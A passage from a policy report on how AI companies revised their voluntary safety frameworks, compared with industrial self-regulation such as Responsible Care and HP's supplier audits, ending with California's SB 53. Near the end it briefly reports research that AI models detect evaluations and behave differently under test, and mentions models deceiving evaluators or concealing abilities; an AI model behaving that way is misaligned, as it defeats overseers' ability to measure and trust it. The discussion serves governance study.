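| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework listed | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

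The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that met it to publish their frameworks. Seven of the twelve frameworks date from February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft that month and finished the document in August.

The six companies without a framework come closest to an open breach, because anyone can see that the document is missing and the date has passed. MiniMax and 01.AI have a possible excuse, since they signed around the time of the summit and the original deadline was close. Others could argue that their models had fallen behind the frontier, but a company in that position could say so in a paragraph.

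### How the frameworks changed

Publishing a framework is easier than following it, and the company can edit the text afterwards. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions of their frameworks, and Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tracked 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which the company undertook to do something, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

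Zhu then looked for material changes, meaning those that altered how a commitment would bind the company, and excluded others, such as moving a paragraph. A change counted if it affected a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how firm the wording was (as when "will" became "may"), what the company would disclose, or what would follow a test result.

Finally, Zhu compared each change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. These examples show how much the accounts vary:

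| Company and date | Earlier text | Later text | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Does not release a "high" risk model | May release one if safeguards bring the risk down | Stated the change |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discusses improvements to the framework every six months | Does so at least every twelve months | Said it was "adjusting" the timing |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example | Drops the figure and refers to "historical rates" | Said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
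| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments | Leaves outside testing to the company's discretion | Did not mention it |
| xAI, June 2026 | Accepts a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a set test | Gives no figure | Published no account of its changes |

Microsoft's entry is the kind of case on which Zhu's two tests differ. A reader of the account learns that the timing changed, but not that the reviews became rarer. The strict test treats such a change as unannounced, and the lenient test does not:

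strict rate = (unmentioned changes + vaguely mentioned changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = unmentioned changes / all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions, all but xAI's four, came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies left 118 unmentioned, which gives the lenient rate of 30%. They mentioned another 134 only vaguely, and counting these as well gives the strict rate of 64%.

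Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 changes to existing commitments, and 75% of them loosened a commitment by weakening it, removing it, or moving it to another document or a non-binding section. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is excluded. It does not count the 173 commitments that companies added. If those are counted as changes, just under half of all changes loosened a commitment.

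Zhu's counts suggest, roughly, that the companies left about 43% of their existing commitments unchanged in substance, loosened about 43% and strengthened about 14%. The frameworks have also become longer.

Companies were also less clear about the changes that loosened their commitments, though this depends on the test:

| Kind of change | Number | Unannounced, strict test | Unannounced, lenient test |
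|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |

The gap between 70% and 52% would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.022), and it has the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient test, the gap almost disappears. Companies left weakenings out of their accounts about as often as strengthenings, but they were more likely to be vague about the weakenings they did mention.

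### Why companies might be vague

Zhu considers two explanations. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each specialist in a large organisation sees only part of the whole, so the person who writes a list of changes will miss many of them. This would explain why the list is incomplete, but not why it leaves out more of the bad news. Zhu therefore thinks decoupling explains the difference better, because an organisation that displays a policy to outsiders will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens.

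That goes a little further than the evidence allows. Meyer and Rowan wrote about the gap between policy and daily work, and a list of changes is not daily work. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives and suggests that the people who write these lists may simply be proud of the new parts.

Language models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. Zhu, who had a hypothesis to test, also wrote the rules for classifying changes and settled the disputed cases. Two other models agreed with the final classification of announcements at 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Readers of a framework can honestly disagree about whether a vague mention counts as an announcement.

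The lenient rate is less stable than the strict one. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate dropped to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and two of Anthropic's revisions accounted for 42% of the changes used to calculate the rates. The results show no sign that this favoured the company, whose strict rates were 56% and 67%, but a replication by people or by another developer's model would be useful. Zhu has published the documents, the classifications and the quotations behind them, so anyone can attempt one.

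No comparable study exists for other industries. A strict rate of 64% may be unusually high, or it may be normal for company policies.

Companies also sometimes changed their commitment documents without giving them a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework but kept the same version label, and the new text no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. The Midas Project, a non-profit, now logs such edits.

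### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise to stop development is the most expensive one a developer can make. Anthropic made such a promise in its first framework, in 2023, and has revised it more than once.

| Framework | What Anthropic undertook to do |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause the scaling of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures |
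| October 2024 | If it could not apply the required safeguards at once, "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
| May 2025 | Pause the training of a model that needed stronger security until that security was in place |
| February 2026 | Delay development as needed if it is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model |

The October 2024 version softened the general pledge, and Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision. A narrower promise remained in place until 2026. If a model in training proved at least as capable as one that required the stronger security standard, Anthropic would pause until it met that standard.

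The February 2026 framework replaced this with a promise that depends on other companies. Anthropic will delay only if it leads the field, and only while it believes its lead is significant. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them by lesser means. The new document separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

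Anthropic announced the main change and gave reasons. In a passage Zhu quotes, it said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that the whole industry needed to address some risks together. It also said it was restructuring the framework before its models reached the higher levels of danger. The new condition implies a view that stopping achieves little if a competitor carries on. A company that paused could lose influence over the technology and leave the frontier to less careful rivals.

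The best-known criticism came from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies. WBUR covered the study that July in a widely shared radio item, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

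Anthropic still received the best grades in the index, a C+ overall and a B− for its safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The previous edition's main conclusion was already that companies' practices were falling short of their promises (Cumming 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

The grades are the panel's judgements, based on public information and on a questionnaire that several companies didn't answer. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, considered the method unsuited to developers that let anyone download their models. The institute is also an advocate. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so it had a particular interest in promises to pause.

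Zhu's quotations support parts of the panel's claim about the four companies. Anthropic's change plainly concerned pausing development, but the changes Zhu quotes from the others are of different kinds. Meta loosened a promise about release. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and listed this among its changes. Google DeepMind began to consider risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses could also weaken each other, since a company that relaxes its safeguards gives its competitors grounds to relax theirs.

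Anthropic's new promise is also harder to check. An outsider with access would have checked the old one by asking whether the security measures were in place when training went ahead. Now the outsider must also judge what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models. Several companies in the field regularly overtake each other, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. The promise could remain in force for years without requiring a delay.

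The announcement left out much else. Zhu counted 86 material changes in this revision, and Anthropic's account did not identify 58 of them under the strict test and 27 under the lenient one. One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has marked up every edit in several smaller revisions, but not in this one, its largest. Zhu traced one of the marked-up revisions and found that the markings covered all five of its material changes.

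The main argument in Anthropic's defence is that a company shouldn't keep a promise on its website if it no longer intends to honour it. If Anthropic had left the old text in place and ignored it when the time came, that would have been decoupling. By changing the text, it gave legislators and customers a more accurate picture of what it would do. The main argument against Anthropic is that a pledge to pause is useful only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and it was already obvious in 2023 that competition would be one of them. On that view, Anthropic withdrew the pledge because of the same competitive pressure it was meant to withstand.

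### Learning or retreat

Developers sometimes have good reason to revise a framework, since the first ones described tests that hardly anyone had run and dangers that no model yet posed. One way to judge a revision is to ask what the company had learned. Google DeepMind may have found that nobody could reliably measure whether AI progress had doubled. Dropping the figure would then be reasonable, but "sharpened" would be a poor description of the change. Meta's earlier framework required it both to reduce the risk of a dangerous model and not to release it, and the later text explains when a successful reduction would permit release. That could be a sensible clarification, and Meta stated it openly. Microsoft linked its less frequent reviews to the timetable of new legal duties. Anthropic's stated reasons concerned its competitive position, which does not reduce the original danger.

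Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them, which also suggests that companies were not only learning about risk. If they were, they would presumably have found some of their rules too lax and others too strict. Zhu cautions that no theory predicts an even split. Companies may have promised too much at first and then corrected themselves, which would also produce mostly loosening.

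If companies weaken their commitments because they promised too much at first, later revisions should weaken them less than earlier ones. At Google DeepMind, the share of weakening fell from 74% to 38% between two successive revisions. At Anthropic, it rose from 82% in the first revision to 93% in the February 2026 revision. At xAI, it went from 63% to 25% and then to 71%. These are too few revisions to settle the matter, but they don't show the companies steadily moving toward promises they can keep.

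A company may also replace one kind of promise with another. Anthropic's 2026 framework added 26 commitments, and the company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders can examine these reports, as METR has done, and may learn more from them than they did from a pledge Anthropic had not yet had to act on. But reporting a risk is much less of a burden than stopping because of it, so the exchange fits the pattern of selective honouring, even though it made the company easier to check in some respects.

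How freely a company should be able to revise its framework depends on the framework's purpose. If it describes the company's current plan, frequent revision is normal and the company need only explain the changes clearly. If it is meant to hold the company to a decision it will later be tempted to abandon, being able to revise it at any time defeats the purpose. Companies have presented their frameworks in both ways. A developer could serve both purposes by promising that any weaker text will apply only to models it has not yet begun to train. It could then still learn from experience, but could not relax a threshold for a model that was about to cross it.

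## Does weak public enforcement make private promises less reliable?

AI developers loosened their safety frameworks while the laws that might have backed them were new, delayed or missing. These cases can't show whether weak law made the promises weak, because there are too few frontier developers, in too few countries, to compare how the same promise fares under strong and weak enforcement. Factories allow that comparison, because companies have for decades promised decent working conditions and less pollution in countries whose inspectors range from strict to absent.

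Suppose an electronics brand makes all its suppliers promise to limit overtime. One supplier is in a country where labour inspectors visit and impose fines, and another is in a country where they never come. The title of *Complements or Substitutes?* (Locke, Rissing and Pal, 2013) refers to a disagreement about how such promises relate to state regulation. If private codes are substitutes for regulation, the brand's code limits overtime even where inspectors never visit. If the two are complements, suppliers keep their promise only where public enforcement supports it.

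Both views can be right, because they may concern different quantities. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50% of suppliers in the lax country limit overtime under the code and only 20% would without it, while in the strict country 90% do with the code and 85% would without it. The code makes more difference in the lax country (30 percentage points against 5), as people who see codes as substitutes would expect. But a customer who wants to know whether a given supplier keeps its word should still trust one in the strict country more, because a larger share of suppliers there comply. That share is also the measure of reliability that matters for checking AI companies.

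The complement view depends on three premises:

1. Inspections and court cases produce evidence that outsiders can use to check a promise.
2. The threat of a sanction makes breaking a promise costly.
3. Firms adjust their practice to the country they work in, even under one global code.

### Certificates where governments are weak

The main support for the substitute view comes from research on ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a firm's effect on the environment. To be certified, a firm sets up procedures, targets and records, and pays an outside auditor to confirm that they exist. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash (2013) studied how the standard spread around the world and found that foreign customers and investors who favoured it pushed firms toward certification only in countries with poor regulatory governance, which the researchers measured by the level of corruption.

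This is probably because foreign buyers can assume that a plant in a well-governed country obeys a decent environmental law, but can't assume this where inspectors take bribes. A careful firm there needs another way to stand out, such as a certificate.

This is good evidence that weak enforcement creates demand for private promises, but it doesn't show whether firms keep them. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) lists the study among research on why companies adopt voluntary programmes, and points out that much less is known about when companies adhere to them. ISO 14001 also sets no limit on pollution, so a heavily polluting plant can legitimately hold a certificate. And where a factory can influence the inspector, it may be able to influence the auditor too. An accredited company issued the certificate held by Ali Enterprises, the Karachi factory that burned down.

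### A promise without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public mostly blamed the chemical industry as a whole rather than individual companies. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

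King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how it worked. About 180 firms, which produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for practices such as a waste-reduction programme but let each firm decide how much waste to cut, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside check and had not expelled any firm for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

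Some scholars still expected the codes to work, because chief executives would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, new norms would spread and good firms would teach the others. Many economists expected opportunism. A dirty firm might join to hide among cleaner ones (adverse selection), or adopt the codes on paper and skip the effort (moral hazard). Membership could then act as a "smoke screen" that made firms look alike and let a careless firm cite its membership after an accident. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding. Since one firm's accident damages every firm's reputation, no firm bears all the harm from its own carelessness.

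King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical firms. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the research covered 1,500 companies and adjusted for plant size and products. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

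The comparison has a selection problem because members were not a random group. Large, well-known companies had the most to gain from a better public image. If they had already made the easy cuts, they would have improved more slowly even without shirking. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it did harm.

It also complicates the complement view, because the United States did have environmental enforcement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could fine a chemical plant for breaking the law, but it had no role in holding the plant to a promise that went beyond the law. Strong public enforcement does not automatically make every private promise more reliable.

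The state did help in another way, through a federal law that since the late 1980s has required plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used those public figures, and without them would have had to rely largely on self-assessments signed by chief executives. This supports the premise that public rules produce evidence outsiders can use, although here the evidence came from a duty to report, not from inspections.

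The American nuclear industry also set its own standards, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox report that the institute twice revealed its private assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which could then inspect for itself. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A nuclear operator who ignored the industry's private standards therefore risked a public penalty, unlike a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care.

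King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often on outside checks. Responsible Care later began to require outside certification.

### When polluters report themselves

Since the mid-1990s the EPA has offered lower fines to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Its fines usually have two parts: the money a firm saved by breaking the rule, and a "gravity" part for the seriousness of the offence. Under its Audit Policy, a firm that finds a violation through systematic self-auditing can avoid the gravity part. A firm that finds one by other means gets that part reduced by 75% (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*). Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

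This offer depends on ordinary enforcement, as two invented examples show. Suppose a plant saved $200,000 by emitting too much, and the gravity part of its penalty would be $100,000. If it reports itself, it pays $200,000. If it keeps quiet, it pays $300,000 when the EPA catches it and nothing otherwise, so silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. Suppose another plant saved $5,000 by neglecting paperwork, and the gravity part would be $45,000. Reporting is cheaper on average for that plant once the chance of getting caught passes 10%. Both thresholds rise if the firm also counts the cost of fixing the violation.

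Lower fines for violations that firms disclose should bring in minor violations more readily than serious ones. Consistent with this, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that disclosed violations concerned reporting more often, and emissions less often, than those the EPA detected itself. Firms may also be better at spotting a missing form than a leaking valve. Critics of the policy complained that it was only a guideline, so firms could not enforce the EPA's promise of lower fines either.

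A firm that uses such a policy also commits itself to keep checking its own conduct. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept this commitment between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed themselves without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

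This only partly supports the premise about sanctions. Regular scrutiny of a whole industry seems to make promises more reliable, but promises that a regulator extracts by threatening a particular firm seem less reliable. Short and Toffel explain this by motivation, since a firm that signs to escape punishment may not care about the aim. But threatened facilities may also be the ones already in trouble, and their managers may lack the skill or money to improve. Facilities were not randomly assigned to make commitments, face threats or receive inspections.

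The finding on surveillance is somewhat more robust than it looks, because regulators tend to watch troubled plants more closely. Those plants are worse at keeping their commitments, which would normally hide a benefit from surveillance. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

### One electronics code in many countries

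The computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) has had a code of conduct for its suppliers since 2002. HP gave researchers access to its supplier audits, which tested 53 items on labour, safety, the environment and management. *Production goes global, compliance stays local* (Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues, 2015) analysed 484 of these audits, covering 261 factories in 14 countries from 2005 to January 2009.

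HP's own staff carried out about nine in ten of the audits and might have been lenient. To check, Distelhorst and colleagues compared scores at 29 factories that professional outside auditors had also examined. HP's staff gave higher scores than the outsiders on labour and the environment and lower scores on health and safety, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also visited 45 factories and found only a few discrepancies, including at a Czech plant that still docked workers' pay as a punishment.

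The main comparison uses the 137 factories that HP audited at least twice. The table gives the average share of items each group complied with at the most recent audit. The two governance scores come from the World Bank, and higher scores are better.

| Factories | Number | Government effectiveness | Political voice and civic freedom | Labour | Health and safety | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
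| High-income countries | 26 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 94% | 71% | 82% |
| Developing countries other than China | 34 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 84% | 73% | 85% |
| China | 77 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 54% | 44% | 69% |

Compliance with HP's code still differed from place to place after Distelhorst and colleagues accounted for the number of audits, management training, the type of product, how much HP spent at the factory and whether the supplier published a social responsibility report. None of these factors reliably predicted compliance.

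However, the pattern doesn't depend only on state enforcement. By the World Bank's measures, governments in the other developing countries were only slightly more effective than China's, but their factories scored 30 points higher on labour. Governments in the high-income countries were much more effective still, and their factories scored another 10 to 14 points higher on labour but no higher on safety or the environment. The other developing countries differ from China most clearly in people's freedom to form independent groups.

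Case studies show how that freedom might matter. In the mid-2000s, electronics factories in Guadalajara, Mexico, made women take pregnancy tests before hiring them and kept agency workers on repeated short contracts to limit their benefits. After HP's auditors pressed suppliers to improve, employers agreed to settle complaints with CEREAL, a local labour rights group. If both sides found a complaint justified, the employer paid compensation under Mexican law. CEREAL dealt with more than 4,000 claims this way, in one to three months each, while the courts took one to three years. By 2009, HP found that none of its Mexican suppliers were breaking the code's rules on agency workers.

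A factory in Shenzhen, China, which Distelhorst and colleagues call Gamma, responded to HP differently. The first audit, in 2007, found eight major and 33 minor violations, and found that the factory had no union. Gamma set up a branch of the official state-run union, chaired by a personnel manager. A year later, only three of the 16 workers interviewed had heard of it. The factory had stopped docking workers' pay for breaking company rules, but it was now underpaying overtime. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds were still doing dangerous work.

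The state did more in the Czech Republic, where regulators were becoming stricter about workplace standards. Their growing strictness and the findings of HP's auditors together improved conditions for agency workers. This is the study's clearest case of public enforcement strengthening a private promise.

The evidence has several weaknesses. China is the only country in its group, so nobody can separate the effect of its weak civil society from the effects of everything else distinctive about it. The data don't cover the factories before HP's programme began, or a group of similar factories outside it. HP audited the riskiest suppliers first, so the results may not hold for others. The comparison is also between different suppliers, mostly run by different managers, so following one manufacturer's plants in several countries would better test whether firms adjust to the host country.

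The code was also less uniform than it looked, because it protected workers' right to organise "in accordance with local laws". Chinese law allows only the official union, so a Chinese factory could comply with the rule on free association even though its workers could not form an independent union. Across all the countries, 87% of the factories complied on this item.

### Codes, laws and the press

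*Codes in Context* covers far more factories. Toffel and colleagues used one auditing firm's records of 44,383 audits between 2004 and 2009, at 21,836 workplaces in 47 countries. Most of the workplaces made consumer goods, mainly clothing. The average audit found 6.38 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, safety and the minimum wage.

Toffel and colleagues estimated how the number of violations changed when a feature of the country rose by one standard deviation:

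| Feature of the factory's country | Change in violations per audit |
|---|---|
| More press freedom | 1.71 fewer |
| Stronger legal protection for unions and collective bargaining | 0.41 fewer |
| More ratified labour treaties | 0.28 fewer (not statistically clear) |
| More international campaign groups | No clear effect |

Press freedom had by far the largest effect, a 27% reduction. Toffel and colleagues suspect that journalists uncover abuses and damage the buyer's reputation by reporting them. This fits the premise that outsiders need evidence, but here reporters supply the evidence, and the state contributes by not interfering with them.

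The labour law result supports the complement view less strongly than it seems to. Toffel and colleagues used an index of the law as written in 2002, and Kanbur and Ronconi found that countries with stricter labour codes tend to enforce them less. A country's written protections may reflect something other than enforcement, such as how much its people value workers' rights. The treaty result also differs from that of Davies and Vadlamannati, who found that ratifying countries had worse practice. However, Davies and Vadlamannati measured only union rights, while Toffel and colleagues left out violations of the right to organise because auditors apply that standard differently from country to country.

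Violations varied much more within countries than between them. By Toffel and colleagues' figures, differences between countries make up roughly 8% of the total variance. A factory's location helps predict whether it keeps a promise, but two factories in the same city can differ far more than two national averages do.

Factories also had about one fewer violation when their buyers came from countries where people expressed more concern for social causes in surveys, but that measure looks doubtful because it consists mainly of questions about the environment and ranks Germany last among the buyers' countries. Audits paid for by the factory found fewer violations than audits paid for by the buyer or an intermediary, much as the auditors hired by Gujarat's plants reported flattering readings.

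All the factories in the study had already accepted a code and an audit, so the study shows where factories follow codes more fully but can't show whether codes improve anything.

### How each cause of weak enforcement affects a promise

These studies did not measure why enforcement was weak. Any link between limited capacity, economic dependence or trade incentives and particular failures of private promises is therefore an inference, based partly on the cases and partly on how each cause works.

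**Limited capacity mainly blocks verification.** A regulator without staff or expertise collects no records, so customers, journalists and researchers have nothing to compare with the company's account. King and Lenox, by contrast, could test Responsible Care because a public body collected the figures in the register of toxic releases. If the EU's AI Office can't recognise a misleading answer about how a developer secures its models, nobody outside the company is likely to. Low capacity also makes it safer for a company to neglect its promises. But it hardly matters for promises anyone can check. For example, anyone can see that six companies have still not published the safety framework they promised at Seoul.

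**Economic dependence mainly lets firms choose which promises to keep.** Officials who depend on a firm may know what it does and still not enforce the law. Chinese law limits overtime to 36 hours a month, but managers at HP's suppliers told researchers that local labour bureaus, worried about jobs and customers' orders, had assured them the limit would not be enforced until overtime reached nearly three times that level. HP's own auditors recorded the hours, so evidence was available, but the factories had no reason to act on it.

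The pattern of improvement in China fits the idea that factories honour commitments selectively. Chinese factories improved clearly on only two labour items, non-discrimination and freedom of association, and a factory could meet the freedom of association standard with a union run by its own managers. They made no progress on hours and wages, which cost money to improve. However, auditors had become stricter about unpaid training time, which may hide some improvement on wages.

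Dependence can also block verification if the government underfunds the regulator or never asks for access, as Holland's work on forbearance suggests. For AI, the parallel would be a government that has a developer's test results but does nothing when the developer drops an expensive safeguard, because it wants the developer's data centres.

Trade incentives can both keep evidence from outsiders and make regulators hesitate to use it. A trade agreement that limits access to source code can keep evidence from an outside auditor. Mock compliance produces paperwork that outsiders mistake for evidence. A tariff threat works more like dependence, because the regulator has the evidence but hesitates to use it. A company that expects this hesitation can neglect its more expensive promises.

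Trade can also make promises more reliable, as it did in Cambodia's garment factories while the United States rewarded good working conditions. HP's supplier audits exist only because HP, a foreign buyer, wanted them. But Distelhorst and colleagues note that buyers seem willing to keep buying from factories that fail their audits, so those factories often lose little business.

| Cause | Main effect on promises | Evidence that would count against this reading |
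|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Outsiders cannot verify them | A well-staffed regulator's records that still leave outsiders unable to judge |
| Economic dependence | Companies can choose which to honour | Small, unimportant firms that drop their expensive promises just as freely |
| Trade incentives | Both | Promises that fare the same in exporting and non-exporting industries |

### Chinese AI developers

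China's leading AI companies are a difficult case for both views. The Indian Express reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model, such as tests of harmful output or of resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. It did not count general statements that a company had tested its model.

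It found such results for 31 releases (3.6%), only nine of which had them at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 presumably had something short of the definition. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three dangers that SemiAnalysis considered (cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control).

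If private promises filled gaps in public rules, one would expect companies in China to have made more of them, because the gap there is wide. China's binding rules mainly govern AI applications and their effects on users. The government's safety framework lists risks such as models that deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities, but SemiAnalysis says it imposes no mandatory duties based on what a model can do.

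The case also doesn't fit a simple version of the complement view, in which promises fail because the state can't enforce anything. The Chinese state has ample capacity to enforce rules and uses it on its priorities, such as political content, but it has no duty to publish results of this kind. Responsible Care failed in a similar way in the United States, where a strong regulator had no part in the promise. Both cases suggest that enforcement supports a private promise only when it covers the same subject.

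However, the figures are weak evidence of broken promises. Only two of the nine companies, MiniMax and Z.AI (which signed as Zhipu), accepted the Seoul commitments, which called for a safety framework but not for published test results with every model. Companies may also have tested models without saying so. Those that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, so officials probably see some results that are not published.

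The percentage is also hard to interpret because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but American companies also release many smaller models, and nobody has counted those in the same way. The 857 models appear to include every release, and a dangerous-capability test would make little sense for many of them.

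If a like-for-like count showed that American companies disclose much more, a federal duty could not explain most of the difference, because there was none for most of the period. Other possible explanations would be pressure from the press, demands from business customers, employees who speak out, and foreign laws. Toffel and colleagues' result on press freedom suggests the press may matter, but extending it from clothing factories to AI companies is conjecture. It would be fairer to count only the most capable models on each side, and then to check whether disclosure rises when a law begins to require it.

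### From factories to AI laboratories

The lesson that carries over most directly is that making a promise is different from keeping it. Weak governments made ISO 14001 certificates more attractive, and every member of a trade association backed Responsible Care, but neither fact showed that participants behaved better. Likewise, the growing list of companies that signed the White House commitments does not show that they are keeping them.

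Under the 2026 White House accord, as under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, competitors write the standards and each company sets its own controls. The accord adds an outside auditor, which Responsible Care at first lacked.

Short and Toffel's findings suggest that governments would get more from steady scrutiny of all developers than from a promise that one developer makes under threat. This is a reasonable guess, but the findings come from American air pollution regulation, where inspectors had decades of experience and every facility already faced legal limits.

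The host country's role transfers only partly to AI. Working conditions are tied to one place, but a company can sell the same model almost everywhere, so a promise about the product may follow the strictest large market, as in Vogel's California effect. A promise about security or halting development concerns what happens inside the company, so its home government will usually matter more. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, which gives researchers far fewer countries to compare than Toffel and colleagues had.

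AI companies also lack an equivalent of the Mexican factory workers, who know whether their employers paid them overtime and can tell CEREAL. People whom a stolen model might one day harm don't know how well the developer guarded it. Only the developer's employees are in a comparable position, and they may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say.

Measurement is also harder for AI models. HP's auditors could read time sheets and look at fire exits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent AI models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A factory manager who unlocks the fire exit on the day of an audit knows that he is cheating, but a model might behave better under test without anybody at the company intending it.

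Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The sentencing software is opaque because of trade secrecy, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it, so forcing the company to disclose how the software works would largely solve the problem. Disclosure helps less when the system games the test. Rost made all the ratings alone, and acknowledges that the weaker results for frontier AI may come from its weaker institutions rather than the technology.

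If Rost is right, better public enforcement would make promises about a company's conduct more reliable, but would help less with promises about how its models will behave. An inspector with access can establish whether a company secured its weights, ran the tests it described or released a model before it had the results. Whether the model is as harmless in use as in testing is a scientific question, and the inspector may know no more about it than the company does.

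The factory research also relies on repeated observations, because Toffel and colleagues found patterns using audits of thousands of workplaces, most of which had several violations. A company may have to act on a promise to stop training a dangerous model only once, and by then its record of keeping or breaking smaller promises may be the only evidence available.

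## Laws that hold companies to their own promises

A legislature can hold AI companies to their promises without writing detailed safety rules. Suppose a developer announces that outside specialists will test every new model for biological dangers before release, then releases one without outside testing. If the announcement is purely voluntary, the developer risks little more than criticism.

There are three ways the law can make it riskier for companies to break their promises. California requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. The EU lets developers sign an official code to show that they meet their legal duties. American consumer-protection agencies need no new AI law to treat a safety announcement as a false claim to customers.

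### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It is the narrower successor to a bill that would have regulated frontier models more heavily, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

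The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

- write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of models it uses internally;
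- publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators by the time it releases a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

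The act concerns catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about the company's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard. A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but the developer chooses the approach.

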